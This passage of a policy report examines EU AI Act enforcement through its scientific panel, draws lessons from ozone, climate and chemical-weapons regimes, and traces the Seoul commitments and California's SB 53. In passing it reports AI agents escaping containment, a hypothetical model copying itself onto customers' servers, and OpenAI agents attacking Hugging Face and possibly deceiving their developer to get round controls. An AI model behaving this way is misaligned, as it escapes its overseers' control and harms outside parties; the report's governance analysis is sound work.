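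Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. He had a point about outside evaluators, since the Act requires developers to test their models but does not say that outsiders must take part. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. It also loses a possible advantage, because the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

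### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission says most of the panel's members work in universities, and the rest in research organisations, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, as chair. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, runs The Future Society, a policy group that campaigns for strict enforcement of the Act. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country can have more than three. Eleven come from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese researcher.

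Bengio is a member too, so he now has a role in three of the six bodies in this report. With one vote in 60, he has much less power here than in the International Report. Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who also helped draft the safety chapter, are on the panel. They know better than most people what the chapter was meant to achieve, but may be slow to notice its faults.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their two-year terms, from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant facts about close relatives. These declarations are public, unlike the UN panel's disclosures. The European Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

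Some cases are still difficult. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The ban on contracts applies to the expert, so it is unclear how far it covers an employer's contracts, though the declaration should at least reveal them. Alessandro Abate of Oxford is on the panel's list, but Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* also names him as Lead Scientific Adviser, a post in the AI Office. If he holds both posts, he could vote to send an alert and then advise the office that receives it.

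### How the panel raises an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. In the second case, the alert could bring the model under the stricter rules.

Members can start preparing an alert at any time without asking the Commission. The panel then votes, and a simple majority of all its members must agree, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant.

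The panel sends the alert through a secure system. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when it has received everything requested. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's national governments. A panel member and two colleagues then advise the Commission on what to do.

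The Commission may ask the developer for documents or evaluate the model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for a model's weights, source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, whereas the UK institute has to negotiate its access.

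### A hypothetical alert and fine

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional American company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year, sells a model in the EU. Academics publish evidence that the model's agents have copied themselves onto customers' servers. Several panel members draft an alert, 34 vote for it, and the panel sends it to the AI Office on 1 March. A week later the office asks for the academics' records, which the panel supplies on 15 March. The office then has until 29 March to decide.

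The Commission informs the AI Board and asks Larkfield for its safety tests. The answers are too vague to settle the matter, so the Commission consults the board and demands access to a version of the model without safeguards. Larkfield offers only the public version. The Commission can now begin proceedings to fine Larkfield for failing to give access. Before imposing a fine, it must send Larkfield its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

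The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

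The Commission would fine Larkfield for refusing access. It can fine a developer only for breaking a rule intentionally or negligently, so an alert or a dangerous model is not enough. If Larkfield had cooperated and the evaluation had confirmed the danger, the Commission could have told Larkfield to add safeguards, and could have fined it only if it refused or had broken another rule.

All this could take months, while customers continued to use the model. In an urgent case, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This gives the EU a published legal route to do what the American government did to Anthropic's models in June 2026 with an export-control order.

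### No known alert so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2026. By late November there was no public report of a qualified alert, and the Commission's account of the panel's latest meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, did not mention one. The panel may still have sent one, because the rules do not clearly require the Commission to publish alerts. They do require it to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with some exceptions.

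The Commission had already begun to act without an alert. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked leading developers about safety, security and outside testing, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

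On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control, recursive self-improvement and the growing difficulty of monitoring models. Within weeks, it used its ordinary advisory role to contribute questions to new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies were asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed.

The Commission can evaluate a model without an alert. An alert is most useful when officials have missed a danger or are reluctant to deal with it, because they must then decide by a deadline. Neither seems to have been true of the summer's incidents, which were already public.

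### What the panel and the Commission can find out

The panel cannot demand anything directly from a developer. Only the rapporteur, the panel member whom officials choose to lead the work, can request documents. At least a third of the panel must authorise the request, and the AI Office can refuse it if it considers it unnecessary or disproportionate. If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and two colleagues can see the documents, so up to 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence for it.

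These limits protect trade secrets, and developers would probably be less open if 60 people could read their files. The panel also needs only a reason to suspect a danger, since proving it is the Commission's job. Published research could be enough, as could testimony from outside experts, which the panel can collect at hearings.

A more serious concern is that the Commission may lack the skilled staff to do its part. Earlier in 2026 the AI Office had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU has since added 38 people, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In November, Finland and Estonia still called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, in a letter described in Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan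 de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. An open letter from The Future Society and others, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission can gain expertise by appointing panel members as evaluators, but the same experts could then raise an alert and carry out the test of whether they were right.

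### What the Commission may ignore

The Commission does not have to act on an alert, even if the panel is unanimous, because Article 90 says only that it "may" use its powers. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses to request documents for the panel, but the panel's regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The office has to inform national governments about an alert only if it plans to act, so they might never hear about one it closed.

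There is a case for leaving the decision to the Commission. Blocking a model can hurt thousands of businesses that depend on it, and courts and the European Parliament can hold the Commission to account in ways they cannot hold 60 part-time experts. If every alert led automatically to sanctions, companies would also have much more reason to pressure individual panel members. But these arguments don't justify letting the Commission close an alert without giving reasons. If it had to publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed, officials could still disagree with the panel but would find it harder to ignore.

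Political pressure makes this a practical concern. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened the EU with serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Almost four months in, the only known enforcement actions were requests for information.

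### Foreign developers and unreleased models

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Before August, however, the Commission depended on foreign developers' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while Anthropic declined to meet MEPs and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Mythos, citing short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would get access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

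A developer can still avoid the rules by staying out of Europe. In El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*, Moës argues that companies will follow the strictest standard everywhere because training a separate frontier model for each market would cost too much. This is plausible for training decisions but less convincing for release decisions, since a company can withhold a finished model from European customers without training another one. It would lose their business, though, and most developers would be reluctant to give up a market as large as the EU.

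The Act is harder to apply to models that are not on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) explains that the Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before they go on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing.

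According to the news site Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replies that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her argument is strongest for a model that the developer later sells, because the developer then has to account for the risks that appeared during development. It is much less clear that the rules cover a model that stays inside the company, even one that attacks outsiders. They could therefore miss the internal use of unreleased models that worried the UK institute's directors. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, but did so voluntarily.

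## How science became binding rules on ozone, climate and chemical weapons

The European Commission can close an alert from its scientific panel without acting on it. Governments were just as free to ignore their advisers on ozone, climate change and chemical weapons. But they repeatedly turned the advice on ozone into tighter limits for every member of a treaty, and they mostly have not done so on climate change. What governments had agreed beforehand explains more of this difference than the quality of the science does.

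### Limits on CFCs

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the layer. Governments agreed on a general treaty in Vienna in 1985 but set no limits until the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Developed countries first had to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer.

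The limits apply to a quantity that any government can calculate. For each chemical *i*, a country adds production (*P*) and imports (*I*), subtracts exports (*E*), and multiplies the result by a weight (*w*) for how much ozone the chemical destroys:

consumption = Σ *w*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ + *I*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of a CFC with a weight of 1, exports 20 of them, and makes 50 tonnes of another with a weight of 0.8. Its consumption is 80 + 40 = 120 weighted tonnes. Members must report their figures every year, and a member's exports should match other members' imports. The protocol also banned members from importing CFCs from countries outside it, which gave producers a reason to want their governments to join.

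### The adjustment rule

The negotiators expected to revise these limits. Under Article 6, members must review the controls at least every four years from 1990, after hearing from expert panels. Three panels now cover the science of ozone, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals.

Article 2(9) lets members act on what the panels report. Members must receive any proposal to tighten a limit at least six months before they meet. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption, so the biggest users could block a change. A later amendment replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing and developed countries. A new limit takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. It binds every member, including any that voted against it,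 and no parliament has to ratify it.

The rule applies only to chemicals the protocol already controls. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members used the rule twice in the treaty's first four years. In London they agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000, and they promised to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). At that review, in Copenhagen, they moved the date to 1996 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting*, 1992). The table shows the most a developed country could consume, as a share of its 1986 level. It leaves out exceptions such as essential uses.

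| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The original schedule would have allowed a developed country to consume, between 1995 and 2000, about four times the amount it consumed in 1986. The London schedule reduced that to about one and a half times the 1986 amount, and the Copenhagen schedule reduced it to a quarter of the 1986 amount.

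### What the science contributed

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, disputes the popular account that scientists agreed and governments followed their advice. He notes that perhaps the most important report on long-term ozone loss came out in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol, and that the scientists who wrote it agreed that ozone was declining but not on why. He gives more weight to the partial ban on CFC spray cans that the United States introduced in 1977. Companies replaced the cans with pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, and American CFC producers, who had lost business, wanted their European rivals to face similar rules. Five firms in four countries dominated world production, so there were few companies to persuade.

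The companies' behaviour supports him. In 1987 representatives of DuPont, a leading CFC producer, told Congress that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. But DuPont and its British rival ICI came to support binding rules, and CFC producers then competed to sell substitutes, as Falkner (2005) describes. A company could doubt the science and still prefer a treaty that applied to its competitors. Benedick (2005) recalled in testimony that the US Senate ratified the protocol unanimously.

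Grundmann accepts that the unexpected discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica made the problem seem urgent. His argument is stronger for the 1987 treaty than for the later adjustments, in which technology experts played a large part. In 1979, two major American studies had found that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% or 50%, however much it spent. Supporters of deeper cuts did not know enough about the industry to disprove these findings.

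The protocol's technology panel, which began work in late 1988, did have that knowledge. It recruited engineers mainly from companies that used CFCs, and at first excluded those from CFC producers. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, employers sent their best people because they already faced a 50% cut and needed help meeting it. The organisers put people with competing interests in the same groups, so that members who knew the subject would challenge exaggerated claims. The panel often reported that industry could cut further and faster than people had thought, and its conclusions usually proved right or slightly cautious.

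The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's formal powers are as modest as those of the AI panels. Under the rules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, members serve as individuals, take no instructions, work by consensus while recording minority views, and may not recommend policy. But governments ask the panel how soon industry can stop using a particular chemical, and its answer is already very close to being a limit.

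### How governments approve climate science

The IPCC, the UN climate panel founded in 1988, works on a much larger scale. Hicks and Ward explain that governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the scientists who lead each working group choose authors from among these nominees and other experts. The unpaid authors assess published research. Experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments then comment on the summary for policymakers.

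At the end, governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without discussing them line by line (IPCC, 2024). Acceptance means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. But they go through the summary line by line, and every government present has to agree to each sentence. The authors attend to make sure the wording still fits the chapters.

Governments insist on this because people use the summary far more than the chapters. *The Politics of Approval* describes how its sentences appear in ministers' speeches and shape negotiations. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Geden (2025) calls this the IPCC's social function, which is to create "a shared basis of reality". The International AI Safety Report cannot do the same, because governments only comment on its drafts.

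Getting governments to agree on a summary takes time and sometimes makes the text less clear. In February 2022, governments spent two weeks on a 35-page summary, partly because they disagreed about the phrase "losses and damages", according to Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*. The phrase is sensitive because poorer countries use a very similar term when they ask richer countries to pay for climate harm. In 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on another summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened it. EcoWatch relied on the only news service allowed in the room, so other journalists could not check the account directly.

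### From the summary to the treaty talks

The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. IPCC reports now feed into the Global Stocktake, a review every five years of whether countries are collectively on course to meet the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. IISD (2023) noted that everything from the IPCC's sixth round of assessments would go into it. But each country sets its own target under the agreement. Unlike with CFCs, countries cannot vote to lower anyone's limit if the stocktake finds that the world is emitting too much.

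Approving an IPCC summary commits a government to little, as a dispute in 2018 showed. At the Paris talks, countries had asked the IPCC to study warming of 1.5°C, and IPCC members approved the report's summary by consensus in October 2018. That December, at climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but four IPCC members, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait, would only "note" it. The climate talks also work by consensus, so the four could block the paragraph welcoming the report, and it was dropped. The final decision a week later welcomed the report's "timely completion" but did not endorse its findings.

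### Adding Novichok to the list

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian double agent with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned using such a poison as a weapon. However, its declarations and routine inspections centre on chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules, and Novichoks were not listed.

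The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts who advise its Director-General. After the attack, the Director-General asked them about new types of nerve agent. The criteria for Schedule 1, the strictest list, include high toxicity and little or no peaceful use. The board can say whether a chemical meets them, but only a member state can propose adding it to the list.

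| Step | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member sends it to the Director-General | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October 2018 |
| Recommendation | The Executive Council, a group of 41 members, has 90 days | It backed the change on 14 January 2019 |
| Objection | The change passes if no member objects within 90 days | Russia objected on 9 April |
| Decision | After an objection, all members decide at their next conference | They agreed by consensus on 27 November |
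| Entry into force | 180 days after notification, for every member | 7 June 2020 |

Russia had put forward additions of its own, and Burundi objected to those on the same day, according to CBW Events (2019). Russia later offered changes to its proposal, the United States and Britain reacted well, and the conference adopted both proposals. Chemistry determined which chemicals members could list, but listing them took a political bargain. The additions were the first changes to the schedules. They brought Novichoks and carbamates, another family of nerve agents, under the treaty's strictest rules on declaration and verification, as Costanzi Research explains.

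The new entries did not cover every similar nerve agent. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with one that, according to the OPCW, was not on the schedule.

### Testing the conditions against AI

Four conditions seem to have mattered in these cases, and climate change met three of them.

| | Ozone | Climate | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
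|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | Since 1989 | Since 1994 | Since 1997 | None that limits models |
| Measurable quantity | Weighted tonnes | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Amounts of named chemicals | Training compute, a rough proxy |
| Data that states can check | Production and trade figures | National emissions reports | Declarations and inspections | Mostly developers' own figures |
| Rule for updating | A vote binds everyone | Countries revise their own targets | A change binds everyone | None between countries |

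Climate policy differs from ozone policy in more than its lack of an updating rule. CFCs were a small part of the world economy and had cheap substitutes, as Grundmann stresses, whereas nearly everything people do produces greenhouse gases. Governments may have accepted a strong rule on ozone partly because they expected tighter limits to be affordable.

Governments have not agreed to any limits on frontier AI models, so the AI panels lack the most basic condition for turning their findings into binding rules. When the ozone panels reported, governments had already accepted limits and only had to decide whether to change the numbers. The closest equivalent for AI is in the EU, where the Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law.

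Danger is harder to measure for AI models than for CFCs, and a treaty's drafters could not solve this just by choosing a number. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, but two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what they can do, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less. Direct tests measure the danger more closely, though the network's institutes got different scores from the same model. A treaty could fix one method for everyone, as the Montreal Protocol did with its weights for ozone-depleting chemicals, which members can adjust as the science improves.

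Checking compliance is harder still for AI. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, so a country cannot easily hide a large breach. In 2018 researchers noticed that the amount of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected, and later traced much of the excess to eastern China. No similar measurement would reveal a model that a company uses only internally. Chemical weapons inspections are a more encouraging precedent, because states have let inspectors into private chemical plants. Inspecting an AI company would need similar consent and much stronger protection for trade secrets, since a model is far easier to copy than a factory.

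Even a good updating rule might be too slow for AI. The London limits took eight months from decision to legal force, and the Novichok proposal took almost 20 months from start to finish. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows fourfold in eight months and 32-fold in 20. An AI treaty would therefore need limits that tighten automatically when a test result passes a set threshold, or a body that can act between meetings.

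AI resembles ozone in one helpful way, because a few companies in a few countries make the most capable models. But unlike DuPont, those companies have no safer substitute to sell in place of their main product. The technology panel's success suggests looking to AI's users instead. Banks and hospitals that depend on AI have their own reasons to want reliable safeguards, and they employ engineers who know what would work.

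### An "IPCC for AI"

Before the Bletchley summit, several people proposed an AI body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of DeepMind, did so in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined a Commission on Frontier AI that would draw on the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the ozone science panel. The main argument for such a body is that governments rarely act together until they agree on the facts. Pouget and colleagues saw shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they also wanted policymakers involved, as in the IPCC.

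Some opponents reject the IPCC model altogether. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* calls the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative". Others think the model is too slow. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* points out that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish, while some in the industry expected human-level AI within three years. The AI panels have largely answered this objection by producing their first reports within months, but neither panel had to negotiate its wording with governments.

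The more serious worry is that governments would weaken the findings. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, but noted that the IPCC had been vulnerable to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. They expected similar pressure over AI, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the dangers. The governments that host those developers would probably fight hardest over the wording.

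Scientific bodies can seek agreement without giving every government a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) favoured supermajority voting, which the General Assembly uses for its most important questions. This would stop a single objector from blocking a finding, though the losing side could more easily disown it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that several bodies produce or review evidence but none builds consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS, the research conference, do this. Agreement among researchers could be influential, but many of them work for AI developers, and no government would have formally agreed to anything.

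*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) observes that the IPCC is only one model among many. The ozone panels have a better record of helping to tighten existing rules, but they are a less useful guide to winning a first treaty, because the first ozone treaty came before them. The IPCC's first report came before the climate convention, so its example is more relevant to AI at this stage.

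Governments could also adopt only the most valuable part of the IPCC's procedure, in which they approve the findings themselves. They could approve a page or two, covering points such as which dangerous abilities have appeared in tests and which safeguards have failed, and leave everything else to the scientists. They would still argue over the wording, but for days rather than weeks, and they would have less room to dispute those findings when negotiating limits.

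## What the assessments have changed in laws and company rules

No treaty limits frontier models, but national laws and companies' own safety rules do apply to them, and scientific advice may have shaped some of these. A rule's resemblance to an advisory body's findings is weak evidence that the body influenced it, because the people who write laws and the people who write assessments read the same research and often know each other.

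### Three tests of influence

Three questions help to show whether a body's advice influenced a law or policy or merely resembles it. Does the law or policy, or the official record of how it came about, cite the body? Did the text change after the advice arrived? Would the government or company probably have adopted the same text without the advice?

Influence is direct if the first two answers are yes and there is good reason to think the outcome would have been different without the advice. It is partial if documents show a link but the advice was one of several causes or reached lawmakers second-hand. It is unproven if the only evidence is that the advice and the rule are similar or appeared around the same time.

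The tests can mislead because officials may cite a body symbolically without being influenced by it, or cite nobody for an idea they absorbed years ago. The third question also always involves some guesswork, so "unproven" doesn't mean that a body had no effect.

### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promised to decide what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

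The commitments do not mention the International Report, whose interim edition came out the same month. Governments at Seoul promised in a separate agreement to support future editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

The testing institutes have a slightly better claim to influence. Companies agreed to consider, "as appropriate", test results from independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments approve of. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the American one, so the British institute counts only as one of the "other bodies". The agreement gives the institutes a role, but it is not evidence that their findings shaped the commitments.

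The main ideas were also older than the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide issued before Bletchley, already described setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if safeguards were missing. *Common Elements*, written after Seoul by the research organisation METR, found that three developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had detailed policies of the kind the commitments describe. All three had published their first versions before the summit, so for the leading companies the Seoul commitments mostly formalised existing practice.

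### How many kept the promise

The summit probably mattered more to the other companies, because it gave them a public deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025, so at least eight signatories were missing from it ten months after the deadline. The frameworks scored poorly, with a median of about 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its competitors on every point would have scored 54%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

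In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of the firmest promises by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the change is hard to reconcile with the promise made at Seoul, which contained no exception for close competition.

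Anthropic could reply that the commitments let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. That clause was sensible when the science was new, but it also lets a signatory abandon almost any promise without formally breaking the agreement. A company's framework becomes harder to ignore when the law requires it, as California's now does and the EU's code of practice in effect does for its signatories.

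### A veto and a working group

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut their models down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe.

Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster, but he wanted a law based on better evidence. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, to lead a working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025. It set out eight principles and took no position on any bill.

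The group wrote that it would "build directly upon" the International Report's account of what AI can do and how it can cause harm. It adopted the report's distinction between risks with established evidence, such as scams and bias, and risks with growing but unclear evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also quoted the report's description of the evidence dilemma in full. Bengio and the more sceptical Arvind Narayanan were among the reviewers of the group's draft.

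The group then recommended policies, which Bengio's experts may not do. It argued that governments that lack evidence should adopt rules that produce some. It said companies should publish more about their models, outsiders should be free to test them, and someone should collect reports of things going wrong. This is probably the clearest example of how the International Report can affect a law even though it may not make recommendations, because another group of experts can draw policy conclusions from it.

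As further evidence, Bommasani and colleagues described how tobacco and oil companies had kept damaging research from the public, though they did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They also cited an index of openness on which major developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society.

### From principles to clauses

The State Senate had already passed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to none in May 2025. It then mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the working group reported, he announced amendments that drew on its recommendations, according to Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill. The amended bill required large developers to publish safety protocols and test results and to report serious incidents.

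The International Report also reached the legislators directly. In an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) twice quoted the report's passage on the evidence dilemma and used the report's three categories of risk to explain what could go wrong.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), credits the working group with "sound principles" and cites its report as evidence of possible catastrophic risks. The Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, claimed in a letter printed by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) that the bill implemented four of the group's main recommendations. But sponsors have a reason to claim expert backing, and the Project also praised a power for the Attorney General that legislators had already removed. The table therefore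 compares the group's recommendations with the final law.

| Working group's recommendation | What SB 53 requires | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how developers assess and reduce risks | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Close |
| Disclose tests before release, including how thorough and independent outside testers were | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part | Partial |
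| Encourage independent evaluation and protect researchers who do it | Frameworks must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators; no audits and no protection for researchers | Weak |
| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors and cases where nobody has broken a law | Protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Partial |
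| Collect incident reports from developers (compulsory) and users (voluntary) | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Close in method, narrow in scope |
| Keep the thresholds for coverage up to date | A state department recommends changes every year, and the legislature decides | Partial |

The group also wanted more openness about training data and how people use AI models. SB 53 covers neither, although an earlier California law deals with training data.

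### What legislators took out

The clearest gap is on independent checks. In July the Assembly committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, and described them as implementing the group's advice. Legislators had removed them by September, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this among the changes made to meet opponents' objections.

The law's wording shows the same change. The group's sixth principle listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature copied that sentence almost word for word into the law's opening section but left out "third-party evaluations".

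Other changes weakened the bill in less visible ways. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The strictest duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up from $100 million. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum penalty amounts to 0.2% of yearly revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act.

Developers also no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Instead, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, which researchers cannot check.

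Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical incident. The July version counted a loss of control if it damaged property, but the final law counts one only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably not qualify on that ground, though it might on another if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The working group wanted incident reports so that officials could learn from early failures, and a rule that requires death or injury will exclude many of them.

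According to testimony transcribed by CalMatters, the final amendments resulted from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties. Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill, told legislators that the amendments brought it closer to the working group's recommendations, and mentioned new transparency duties for smaller developers. His description fits those duties, but it is strange given that the bill had just lost its audit requirement.

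SB 53 gives company frameworks some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty, which was not true under the Seoul commitments. But the developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and nothing in the law required the company to keep that pledge.

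### How much credit the experts deserve

California would probably have passed some frontier AI law without the working group. Wiener had already got one through the legislature, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the group's draft principles as surprisingly similar to that bill, which Newsom had vetoed. The major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, as the text of SB 53 states.

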